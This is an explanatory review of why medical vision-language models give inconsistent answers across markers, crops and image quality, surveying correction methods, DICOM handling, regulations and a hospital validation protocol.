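A model that gives the same answer whether the finding is visible, covered or erased may be relying on prior knowledge or on real evidence outside the mask. A radiologist has to read the masked image to tell which is more likely.

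The best pattern is an answer that stays the same with a new marker or a control mask but changes when the finding is removed. This shows that the answer depends on the right part of the image, at least for the kinds of scans and questions tested, but not that the model interprets that part correctly. For example, a model that classified every visible nodule as malignant would be wrong about every benign one. It would still pass both tests, because its answer would stay the same whether a box or an outline marked the nodule and would change once the nodule was gone.

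## Ways to make answers more consistent

The easiest way to stop the choice of marker from changing an answer is to use the same marker every time, such as a thin outline that the hospital's software always draws. Software can also learn which marker to use, as in the method that Huang and colleagues tested. But the model itself stays as sensitive to markers as before, so another marker might still have led to a different answer.

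Other methods change the model or how it produces an answer, but researchers tested most of them only for accuracy. Training with a penalty for disagreement reduced a flip rate most clearly, but that experiment varied the wording of the questions, not the images.

### Training on marked images

*Guiding Medical Vision-Language Models with Explicit Visual Prompts* presents MedVP, a system that draws its own markers and trains a model to use them. A language model first reads the question and names the organs or diseases worth marking. For "Does the kidneys look abnormal?", it should return "kidney" and "disease". A detection program then looks for these in the image and returns their coordinates. Software draws a randomly chosen shape (scribble, rectangle or ellipse) there and adds a sentence to the question telling the vision-language model to pay attention to the marked area.

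The team trained a version of ViP-LLaVA on the marked images. The table gives its accuracy on closed questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PMC-VQA, a multiple-choice set built from figures in medical articles:

| | VQA-RAD | SLAKE | PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | 92.9 | 87.2 | 54.1 |
| Trained with markers, tested with mixed shapes | 97.3 | 92.9 | 58.3 |
| Tested with scribbles only | 96.1 | 91.8 | 58.2 |
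| Tested with rectangles only | 96.4 | 91.4 | 58.2 |
| Tested with ellipses only | 96.8 | 92.5 | 58.1 |
| Tested with 80% of markers removed | 96.9 | 89.5 | 57.9 |

Training with markers raised accuracy by four to six points. The team ranks ellipses first and scribbles last, but the evidence for this order is weak. On VQA-RAD, the gap between them is at most three questions. Ellipses did worst on PMC-VQA, and scribbles did best on SLAKE's open questions.

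Similar accuracy across shapes is a good sign, but the team did not measure flip rates, so the evidence for MedVP concerns only accuracy.

Removing most of the markers at test time lowered the score by 3.4 points on SLAKE and by less than half a point on the other two sets. The team suggests that the model had learned to locate the regions of interest, helped by their similarity in the training and test images. If so, the benefit may not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of scan. An early training stage also used descriptions of all 642 SLAKE images, so the SLAKE scores may be too high.

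Training took 2 to 20 hours per question set on four consumer graphics cards, plus 9 hours for the detection program. A language model and the detection program must also run before the main model can answer each new question. Wrongly predicted boxes can do harm, and even correct markers sometimes misled the model. For example, when asked how many kidneys there were, it could count the markers instead.

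### Giving the region to the model separately

If the region is given to the model as a separate input, the image stays unmarked, so no line covers the tissue and no colour or line width can vary. *MedP-CLIP* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds such an input to a model that matches images with texts. A small encoder turns a point or box into codes for its position and type, and turns a mask into a grid of codes that the model adds to the codes of the image patches. Attention then runs in both directions between the point or box and the patches, so the final code for the image emphasises the chosen region but still uses the rest of the image.

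The team tested the model on Br35H, a set of brain scans with and without tumours. Accuracy was 58.6% with no region marked, 69.8% with a point, 79.4% with a box and 78.9% with both. Br35H has tumour outlines for only 801 of its 3,000 images, so if only scans with tumours received a box, the box revealed part of the answer. A larger version of the model reached 92.5% with a point and a box, but BiomedCLIP scored 92.0% with no region marked.

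These results also show that giving the model a location as a separate input, instead of drawing it on the image, doesn't make answers consistent. Accuracy was 9.6 percentage points higher with a box than with a point, so the answer must have changed on at least 9.6% of the images. In one published example, the model labelled a liver cyst as the gallbladder when given a point and as the pancreas when given a box, and got it right only when given several points. Peng and colleagues suggest that the long shape of the box resembled a pancreas.

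The team also built the same encoder into LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions, and trained the combined model on questions about marked regions. It reached 68.0% precision, compared with 64.9% for MedPLIB, an earlier medical model that accepts regions as input. The team did not measure a flip rate here either.

The main drawback is the amount of training data needed, which was 97.3 million pairs of regions and descriptions from 6.4 million images. Once the model is trained, the extra input barely slows it. The smaller version processes 269 images per second with a region and 273 without.

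Chang and colleagues' model, MedSIGHT, also gives the language model separate codes for regions, but it finds the regions itself. It uses twenty learned queries to search a detailed version of the image for organs and abnormalities, then passes the resulting codes to the language model alongside the ordinary patch codes. Removing the region codes lowered accuracy on closed questions from 79.9% to 72.8% on VQA-RAD and from 70.9% to 66.8% on SLAKE. But accuracy rose from 51.3% to 54.7% on the medical part of MMMU, a test of university-level knowledge.

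MedSIGHT does not need anyone to mark the image, so it avoids differences between marker styles. But a doctor who wants to ask about one of several nodules has to describe it in words. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy and the quality of the model's outlines, but not whether its answers change when the image is cropped or otherwise reframed.

### Steering the answer towards a region

*Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model generates an answer without retraining it. The method needs a mask or box of the region and runs the model in two ways for every token of the answer.

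One run emphasises the region. The method multiplies the attention weights of the region's visual tokens by a factor, such as 3, and rescales all the weights so that they still sum to 1. If the region had 10% of the attention, it now has 25%. The other run almost removes the region by multiplying its visual tokens by 0.01. The method then combines the two runs:

score of answer k = γ × log P(k, region emphasised) − (γ − 1) × log P(k, region suppressed)

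The setting γ controls the strength of the correction and is typically 1.3 or 1.5. If "yes" has a probability of 60% with the region emphasised and 40% with it suppressed, the combined probability at γ = 1.5 is 69%. If both runs give 60%, the combined probability is also 60%, because the region made no difference. The formula can also produce an answer that neither run favoured. If "yes" has a probability of 45% with the region emphasised and 20% with it suppressed, the combined probability is about 60%.

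The team tested a general medical model and versions of it that they had trained further on each question set:

| | Chest X-rays | SLAKE | Eye ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medical model | 47.2 | 50.0 | 61.8 |
| With region guidance | 50.8 | 55.1 | 65.7 |
| Further trained model | 69.3 | 82.3 | 89.8 |
| With region guidance | 78.0 | 83.1 | 92.1 |

Accuracy rose in all six comparisons, but the published percentages are consistent with tests of only 254 questions each. If so, the general model answered 9, 13 and 10 more questions correctly, and the models with further training answered 22, 2 and 6 more.

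Liang and colleagues also compared their method with simpler changes to the picture. They cropped it to the region or to the middle 80%, blacked out the background, or drew a thin red box. Their method did better than cropping or blacking out the background. The red box was the most reliable of these simpler changes, with a steady improvement on all three sets.

Crops had mixed effects. Cropping to the middle of the picture clearly helped on chest X-rays. This crop doesn't point to any region, so the gain must have come from something else, such as the larger scale. On eye ultrasound, every crop lowered accuracy. The team suspects that the crops cut off text that had been helping the model. If so, the uncropped scores may partly reflect a shortcut.

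The method needs no extra training, but it roughly doubles the computation for each answer and requires access to the model's internal values, which commercial services rarely provide. It also needs a region of the image to be specified. When a segmentation program supplied the regions instead of expert boxes, the gain on chest X-rays fell from 3.5 to 0.8 points for the general model and from 8.7 to 7.5 points for the further trained one. Liang and colleagues report no flip rates, so this is another method with evidence only for accuracy.

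*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* describes a correction that directly targets answer flips. It compares the model's internal values for an original image with those for a slightly altered copy that changed the answer, and uses many such pairs to find the directions in which the values shift. When the model is nearly undecided on a new image, the method weakens the values along those directions. It tries to restore the model's original answer, whether or not that answer was correct. It also has to be calibrated separately for each model, dataset and kind of change, so a version calibrated for blur might not work for boxes.

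### Voting and declining to answer

Software can show the model the same image with different markings or framings and take the majority answer. This works well if the errors are independent, but the answers all come from the same model, which may misread the same lesion every time.

Here is an invented test of 100 yes/no questions, each asked with a box, an outline and an overlay. Average accuracy is 70% in both columns:

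| Markers with a correct answer | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 34 | 60 |
| Two | 44 | 10 |
| One | 19 | 10 |
| None | 3 | 20 |
| Correct by majority vote | 78 | 70 |

Voting gains eight points when errors are independent but nothing when they are shared, because it then makes as many cases wrong as it corrects.

Declining to answer unless all three votes agree has the same weakness. If errors were independent, the system would answer 37 questions and get 34 right. With shared errors, it would answer 80 and get 60 right, or 75%, because all three votes would agree on the 20 cases that the model always gets wrong.

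*EVADE* (Raiaan and Fahad, 2026) tested both approaches on medical questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first test, voting over repeated replies to the same image, scored 56% on VQA-RAD, 56% on SLAKE and 32% on a set of pathology questions, while a single direct answer scored 74%, 71% and 64%. Step-by-step reasoning probably caused most of this loss, since a single reasoned reply scored about as badly as the vote. Voting gained only 0.8 to 1.7 points over that single reasoned reply, as expected if the replies shared most of their errors.

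Their own system, EVADE, uses a second view of the image. It works as follows:

1. The model answers from the whole image. If its confidence is high enough, the system accepts the answer.
2. Otherwise, the model names the most relevant region, and software crops and enlarges it.
3. The model answers again from the crop. If the two answers agree and at least one is confident enough, the system accepts them.
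4. If they disagree, the model looks at both pictures together and answers once more. The system accepts this answer if the model is confident, and otherwise declines.

The system's confidence scores became more realistic. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 24–39 percentage points to 17–28. Its answers did not clearly improve, as the outcomes per 100 questions show:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
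|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, always answering | 74 | 26 | 0 |
| VQA-RAD, EVADE | 70 | 27 | 3 |
| SLAKE, always answering | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| SLAKE, EVADE | 57 | 28 | 15 |
| Pathology, always answering | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Pathology, EVADE | 49 | 22 | 30 |

On SLAKE, the system declined to answer 15% of the questions but gave only about one fewer wrong answer per hundred. On pathology, it avoided 14 wrong answers but also lost 15 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

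The location of the crop hardly mattered. The model's own crops overlapped the annotated region much better than random crops did (0.31 versus 0.13 on SLAKE), but random crops gave almost the same confidence and ranking scores. Raiaan and Fahad conclude that the benefit comes from checking for agreement rather than from a better view of the evidence. EVADE needs about two calls to the model per question, compared with five for the vote. Raiaan and Fahad did not test whether EVADE's final answers vary less when the presentation changes.

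Pooling predictions over altered images can also reduce accuracy. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026), pooling improved results for only one of 12 combinations of model and medical dataset. The accuracy of one bowel-tissue classifier fell from 88.1% to 59.6% with 50 altered copies of each image. The alterations made the images unlike those the classifier had learned from, so pooling more copies added more of the same error. The models tested were ordinary image classifiers, which don't answer questions in text.

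Research outside medicine suggests two ways to improve voting. *Diversity Matters* (2026) found that voting generally helped more when a model's predictions were less dependent on one another, although this did not hold for a very hard set of mathematics questions. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that averaging the probabilities worked better than counting votes, because a 51% "yes" then counts for less than a 99% "yes". Neither method helps if the model is confidently wrong under every presentation.

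A fixed vote has one advantage over a single answer, which is that the result cannot depend on which marker a doctor would have chosen if software always draws the same three markers from the same mask. This consistency comes from the procedure and is not evidence that the answer is right.

### Penalising disagreement during training

Training can also target consistency itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, trained MedGemma-4B on pairs of yes/no questions with the same meaning. Let p be the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with the first wording, and p′ those with the second. The penalty for disagreement is

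disagreement = ½ × [D(p‖p′) + D(p′‖p)], where D(p‖p′) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / p′ₖ)

This is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If "yes" has 80% with one wording and 40% with the other, the penalty is 0.36. The full loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, adds a term for the correct answer y:

loss = disagreement + λ × [−log p(y) − log p′(y)]

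The team set λ to 1. To use the same loss for markers, one would keep the question fixed and compute p and p′ from two markings of the same image, such as a box and an outline made from the same mask.

The method lowered the flip rate without a clear loss of accuracy, at least for reworded questions. On 158 questions about chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, the flip rate fell from 14.6% to 4.4% (23 questions to 7). Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a change that could easily be due to chance. On 250 questions about Spanish X-rays, which the model had not trained on, the flip rate fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%.

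The method also took little training. The team used 500 question pairs and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to about 0.1% of the model. They kept the image encoder fixed because they had traced the problem to the processing of text. A version for image markers might have to train the encoder too, since a box and an outline are already different inputs to it.

### How a consistent model can be wrong

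Training needs the accuracy term as well as the disagreement penalty. When Sadanandan and Behzadan used the penalty alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made its answers consistent but reduced its accuracy to chance.

The penalty falls when the model's answers agree, even if they are wrong. Suppose the correct answer is "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 30% with a box and 60% with an outline. Moving both to 90% removes the disagreement just as well as moving both to 10%. The model can also easily make the two match by relying on the question and ignoring the image, because the question is the same under both markers while the visual codes differ.

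Correct answers in the training data don't fully prevent this, because a model that always answers "yes" still does well on the accuracy term if "yes" is usually correct. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan measured how often answers were consistent and also stayed the same when the image was removed. On the Spanish X-rays, consistency training raised this share from 9.1% to 53.8% in one version and 60.7% in another. Such answers can still come from a correct reading, but an increase this large suggests the models became consistent partly by relying less on the X-rays.

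One proposal is to reward consistency only when the answer differs from the one the model gives without an image. This would remove the incentive to ignore the image, but it would also withhold the reward from correct readings that match the answer given without an image.

Another approach is to add images without the evidence. A loss for yes/no questions with an "unsure" option could combine four terms:

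loss = accuracy + λ × disagreement − μ × log P(unsure | finding covered) − ν × log P(correct answer | other area covered)

The weights λ, μ and ν set the importance of each term. If a model always answers "yes", its answers never disagree, but the third term adds 4.6μ to its loss if it gives "unsure" a probability of 1% when the finding is covered. The last term stops the model from answering "unsure" whenever an image contains a patch.

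*ORGANIC3D* (2026) presents a training method for CT models that compares the model's response when the relevant organ is erased from the image with its response when a control organ is erased. The method doesn't set a fixed answer for the altered image because, as the paper points out, erasing an organ removes the evidence for a disease but doesn't establish that the organ is healthy. Training the model to answer "no" would therefore teach it something false, while keeping the original answer would teach it to infer the finding from its surroundings.

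Pairs of real images avoid the signs of editing that a model might learn to recognise. Zafar and colleagues train on pairs with similar CLIP embeddings but different correct answers. In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang and colleagues also combine consistency training, in their case on reworded questions, with contrastive training meant to weaken biases learned from the training data.

Training on edited images can strongly affect how a model responds to missing evidence. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, MedScope-4B still reported 68.0% of erased lesions after training on only unedited pairs, compared with 11.9% after training on only edited images. The experiment didn't penalise the model for answering differently when the marker changed, so it leaves open whether one model can learn to ignore a redrawn outline and still notice when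 the lesion inside it is gone.

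## What inconsistent answers mean for clinical use

A hospital may hold several versions of the same scan, and a doctor who asks a vision-language model about it may not know which version the model received. If the answer depends on the version, two doctors can get different answers about the same patient. The experiments in the previous sections show that answers to stored images change, but they did not measure patient outcomes, so the harms described here are inferences from how doctors would use the answers.

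### How one scan becomes several pictures

Detection software is one source of extra versions of an image. Siemens Healthineers' *DICOM Conformance Statement AI-Rad Companion Chest X-ray VB10A* (2023) describes a product that looks for five findings on chest X-rays, including collapsed lungs and lesions. It produces a separate colour picture, a set of outlines that viewing software can draw over the original X-ray, and a structured report. The report gives the coordinates of each finding and a confidence score from 1 to 10, and tells users to assess the original images before making any decision.

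A vision-language model could receive any of these. If it also received the finding's name and confidence score, it could simply repeat them.

People also create new versions of an image. Ultrasound operators measure lesions with calipers, and many machines save the calipers as part of the picture. A radiologist may outline a tumour to plan treatment. Another doctor may take a screenshot of the scan, crop out the patient's name and send it through an app that compresses it. The screenshot also captures the contrast, zoom and markers that were on screen.

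### Separate marks and burned-in marks

How the software stored the marks determines whether anyone can recover the unmarked image. Hospitals keep most scans in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which can store marks separately from the scan's pixels.

Marks can be stored separately from the scan in an overlay plane, a grid that records which positions are marked. According to DICOM (2024), an image can have up to 16 overlay planes, and a label can show whether a person or a program made the marks. Marks can also be stored in a presentation state, which DICOM (2026) defines as a separate set of display instructions. It can specify the contrast, the area to show, any rotation, and annotations such as text and outlines. Both methods leave the scan's pixels unchanged, so software can still send the model a clean copy. Intelerad's *Displaying the Image Overlay*, a help page for a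 hospital image viewer, explains how to hide an overlay to see the image beneath it.

But storing overlays separately does not guarantee a consistent display. DICOM leaves an overlay's colour and brightness undefined unless a presentation state controls them. Intelerad's viewer draws overlays in white, and another viewer could use red. An image may also have several presentation states, and the standard does not specify how a viewer selects one. Two doctors could therefore take different screenshots of the same file without changing any settings. IHE's *AI Results*, a set of technical rules for storing and displaying AI findings, includes baseline display requirements that may reduce these differences.

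Burned-in marks are part of the image itself. No software can recover the pixels under an opaque line from that copy. A translucent tint is partly reversible if its strength α and its colour are known:

original pixel = (new pixel − α × colour) / (1 − α)

The 40% red tint in the second section turned a grey level of 100 into 162 in the red channel, and reversing it gives (162 − 0.4 × 255) / 0.6 = 100. Rounding and compression make this less exact in practice, and a screenshot doesn't record the tint's settings. An image editor can fill in the area under a line, but it has to invent the tissue there, which would be unsafe for a diagnosis.

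Conversion can also remove detail in unmarked parts of the image. The colour picture from the Siemens Healthineers product has 8 bits per colour channel, which allows 256 levels of grey. X-ray detectors commonly record 12 bits, or 4,096 levels. A conversion that keeps the full range merges every 16 original levels into one.

The dependable solution is to go back to the original file, and DICOM files contain some information that helps with this. DICOM (2026) labels each image as original or derived. A derived image also needs a new identifier if its changed pixels are expected to affect how a professional interprets it. If an image has ever undergone lossy compression, which discards detail, a flag records this permanently, even after somebody converts the image to an uncompressed format.

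The "Burned In Annotation" flag shows whether an image contains enough text to identify the patient and the date. An X-ray with a box around a nodule but no name on it could correctly have the value "NO", so software that relied on the flag to select unmarked images would let boxed ones through. If the flag is missing, the image may or may not contain identifying text. An ordinary screenshot usually loses the flag and other such labels.

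### What a 10% flip rate could mean

Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 1,000 patients' chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, and the model's answer differs between the clean X-ray and a marked screenshot in 10% of cases. For 100 patients, the answer would depend on which picture the doctor sent. Some of these changes may be random variation rather than an effect of the marks.

In each of those 100 cases, one of the two yes/no answers must be wrong. The harm depends on the kind of error. A false alarm may lead to another scan or an unnecessary wait, while a missed pneumothorax can be dangerous. The table counts a miss as 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That weight is only an illustration, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

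| Effect of using the screenshot | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in weighted harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 more false alarms | −10 | +100 |
| 50 more false alarms, 50 fewer in other patients | 0 | 0 |
| 90 fewer false alarms, 10 more misses | +8 | +110 |
| 90 more false alarms, 10 fewer misses | −8 | −110 |

In the third row, accuracy rises by eight points, but the model misses the pneumothorax in 10 more of the 50 patients who have one. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would prefer the screenshot. In the second row, overall accuracy doesn't change, but 50 patients get a false alarm that they would not have had with the clean image.

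The harm from a wrong answer also depends on how the answer is used. If a radiologist reads every X-ray soon afterwards, most misses may cause only a short delay. If the radiologist uses the model's answers to choose which X-rays to read first, a patient with a missed pneumothorax could wait much longer.

Consistent answers can cause a different problem. A doctor who is unsure about an answer may ask again with a new screenshot and feel reassured when the model repeats itself. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time on a yes/no question. If its two answers had independent errors, an answer that it gave twice would be right 94% of the time:

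0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

If the second answer always repeats the first, the figure stays at 80%, and the doctor learns nothing new. The voting experiments in the previous section suggest that repeated answers from one model are often closer to this second case.

Published test results also may not apply to a particular hospital. A developer may have tested the model on clean images, while local doctors send screenshots. The model could also score higher on public test questions with helpful arrows than it would on a hospital's scans without them.

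### Blur, noise and compression

Two images of the same patient can differ in quality as well as in how they are marked. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of common quality problems using 200 brain MRI images, 200 chest X-rays and 200 OCT images (cross-sections of the retina). Half of each set showed disease. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, a crop or a rotation, either weakly enough to leave the image readable or strongly enough to make it unusable.

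The six models included GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and BiomedCLIP. All are now dated. The table gives the overall results in percent:

| | Brain MRI | Retinal OCT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 64.5 | 60.2 | 60.4 |
| Relative change with weak artefacts | −3.3 | −9.1 | −10.5 |
| Unusable images flagged as poor quality | 19.4 | 12.8 | 11.5 |

The changes are relative to the original accuracy, so they amount to roughly 2, 5 and 6 percentage points. Some individual effects were much larger. For example, weak noise lowered BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays from 76.0% to 46.6%.

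Some image changes improved accuracy. Weak cropping raised the accuracy of one version of Claude on brain MRI to 73.9%, a relative gain of 13%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the crop removed empty background and made the tumour more prominent. Uneven brightness also raised GPT-4o's accuracy on brain MRI, though possibly because the model refused fewer questions. The team counted refusals as errors, so a change in accuracy does not always mean that the model changed a diagnosis.

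The low rates in the last row matter for safety, because a model that answers from an unusable image gives the doctor no sign that a better one is needed. A fixed answer format can make this worse. One version of Claude flagged 63% of badly distorted brain images when it could answer freely, but only 5% when it had to reply in a fixed format. A hospital that wants warnings about poor images should therefore use a format that includes an option to flag them.

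In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 kinds of change on eight types of medical image, including JPEG compression, blur, metal streaks on CT and shadows on ultrasound. They set five levels of severity for each change, using a standard measure of image similarity. Accuracy on 500 medical questions fell by less than 8 percentage points for four of the five models, including 3.1 points for MedGemma. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by 36.1 points, from 67.0% to about 31%.

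Gemini had the highest accuracy on clean images, so a hospital that compared only clean scores would have picked the model whose accuracy fell most on altered images. Lost detail alone can't easily explain such a large drop, because the other models did much better on the same kinds of altered images. Refusals or unreadable answers may have contributed.

Compression had a particularly large effect on models that draw their own boxes. After training for this task, MedGemma placed its box roughly correctly on 65.4% of clean images and 22.3% of altered ones. Across the trained models, compression alone lowered accuracy by 32.9 points. A system that first finds a lesion and then answers from the crop could therefore fail at the first step if given a compressed screenshot.

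Typical quality changes seem to matter about as much as the choice of marker. Across 12 drawings of the same mask, the gap between the best and worst ranged from about 6 to 17 points. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, and because the marker figures are best-to-worst gaps. Also, neither Cui and colleagues nor Cheng and colleagues report flip rates.

### How much radiologists vary

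Radiologists are inconsistent too. In *Abdominal and Pelvic Computed Tomography (CT) Interpretation*, Abujudeh, Boland and colleagues (2010) had three experienced radiologists reread CT scans without seeing the original reports. Their new reports had major discrepancies with the originals in 26% of cases when a colleague had written the original, and in 32% when they had written it themselves. Compared with these rates, a model with a 10% flip rate might look reliable.

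The two figures measure different things, though. A CT report covers many organs and may include recommendations, so it allows many more disagreements than a single yes/no question. A fair comparison would give radiologists and the model the same questions about the same pictures, with enough time between readings for the radiologists to forget the cases. It would also include repeated readings of identical pictures.

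Marks and suggestions from software also influence radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a category supposedly suggested by AI. Very experienced readers chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. These suggestions were written, so a box alone could have a smaller effect.

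Evidence from real clinics concerns older detection software, not vision-language models. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) studied US clinics before and after some of them introduced software that marked suspicious areas. The biopsy rate rose by about 20% at clinics that adopted it, without a clear gain in the share of cancers found. The study was observational, but it shows that marks on an image can affect what happens to patients.

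A radiologist knows that a red box is not part of the patient and can hide it, look at earlier scans or ask for another view, while a model may receive only one screenshot. A second radiologist with different weaknesses may also catch what the first one missed. If many hospitals use the same model with the same marker, they may all get the same wrong answer for similar patients.

A doctor and a model are not independent checks on each other if both see the same misplaced box. A hospital could reduce the risk that the box misleads both by having the doctor record an opinion from the unmarked scan before seeing the box or the model's answer.

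### What US and EU rules ask for

The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, has non-binding guidance from 2022 on software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. It asks manufacturers to describe the shape, size, colour and border of every mark, and whether the mark overlaps the region it marks or sits beside it. It also asks them to justify how far their results apply to different scanners, scanning protocols and image characteristics.

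The list of suggested tests does not include redrawing a mark in another style, which makes sense for this kind of product because it produces the marks for a doctor to look at. The closest test compares the same films digitised several times on different scanners. The guidance doesn't cover software that assesses whether a disease is present or how likely a lesion is to be malignant, so many of the vision-language models discussed here would fall outside it.

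A more relevant FDA recommendation is that manufacturers comparing a new product with an older one check whether the two mark the same places. The agency notes that two products with similar detection and false-alarm rates may mark different structures, which could matter clinically. The same reasoning supports comparing a model's answers case by case.

FDA has also drafted broader guidance for AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. In early 2026, the agency still listed the final version among its planned documents.

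In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation requires software to be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Article 15 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. A model whose diagnosis changed with the colour of an outline would fit poorly with both aims. However, these provisions are general and do not themselves require testing a model on differently marked copies of the same image.

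### A test a hospital could run

A hospital can check for these problems before using a model. The test below combines the paired design described earlier with some of the FDA's advice on testing detection software, such as fixing the analysis in advance and keeping the test cases separate from development.

1. **Trace the images.** Staff list every route by which a picture can reach the model and save the exact file that arrives. This shows whether the model receives the original, a colour copy or a compressed screenshot.
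2. **Choose the cases.** For each type of question, the hospital collects consecutive local cases and adds extra ones with the disease. Radiologists or later test results supply the correct answers. Radiologists also check that each altered picture still contains enough evidence.
3. **Make the versions.** Each case gets a clean image, the hospital's usual markers, a screenshot and a compressed copy. Everything else stays the same.
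4. **Repeat identical pictures.** The model answers each version twice, to measure random variation.
5. **Test for evidence and false marks.** Some copies have the finding or a control area covered, and a few have a box around healthy tissue. The answer options include "cannot tell".
6. **Count the errors by type.** The results list new misses, new false alarms, corrected errors and refusals separately, with confidence intervals.

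The hospital should set its limits before seeing the results, and the limits should depend on the question. A limit of 5% might be reasonable for answers that change from one harmless description to another, but far too high for missed collapsed lungs.

The number of cases with the disease matters most for ruling out new misses. If a model makes no new misses in n such cases, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 2% takes about 150 cases with the disease and no new misses. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital would need about 3,000 consecutive studies to find that many, so it makes sense to add extra cases with the disease.

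Adding them distorts the overall flip rate, so the hospital has to weight the results back to its normal mix of patients. If answers change in 12% of cases with the disease and 6% of cases without it, and 5% of patients have the disease, the expected rate is

0.05 × 12% + 0.95 × 6% = 6.3%

Estimating the overall rate of changed answers takes fewer cases than estimating the rate of new misses. If 30 of 300 answers change, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 14%.

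If the model fails only with screenshots, the hospital can block them and have its software fetch the original file. If one style of marker causes the errors, software can use stored coordinates to draw a safer style of marker on a clean copy of the image. If the model keeps its diagnosis when the finding is covered, and radiologists judge that the rest of the image doesn't support that diagnosis, changing the marker won't solve the problem. In that case, the hospital should not use the model for that question.

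A pass applies only to the setup tested. A new model, a viewer update or a different outline colour could change the results, so the hospital should repeat the test after any of these changes. It should also replace some of the cases each time and keep the cases from the developer, because a model tuned to the same 300 cases could pass without becoming more reliable.
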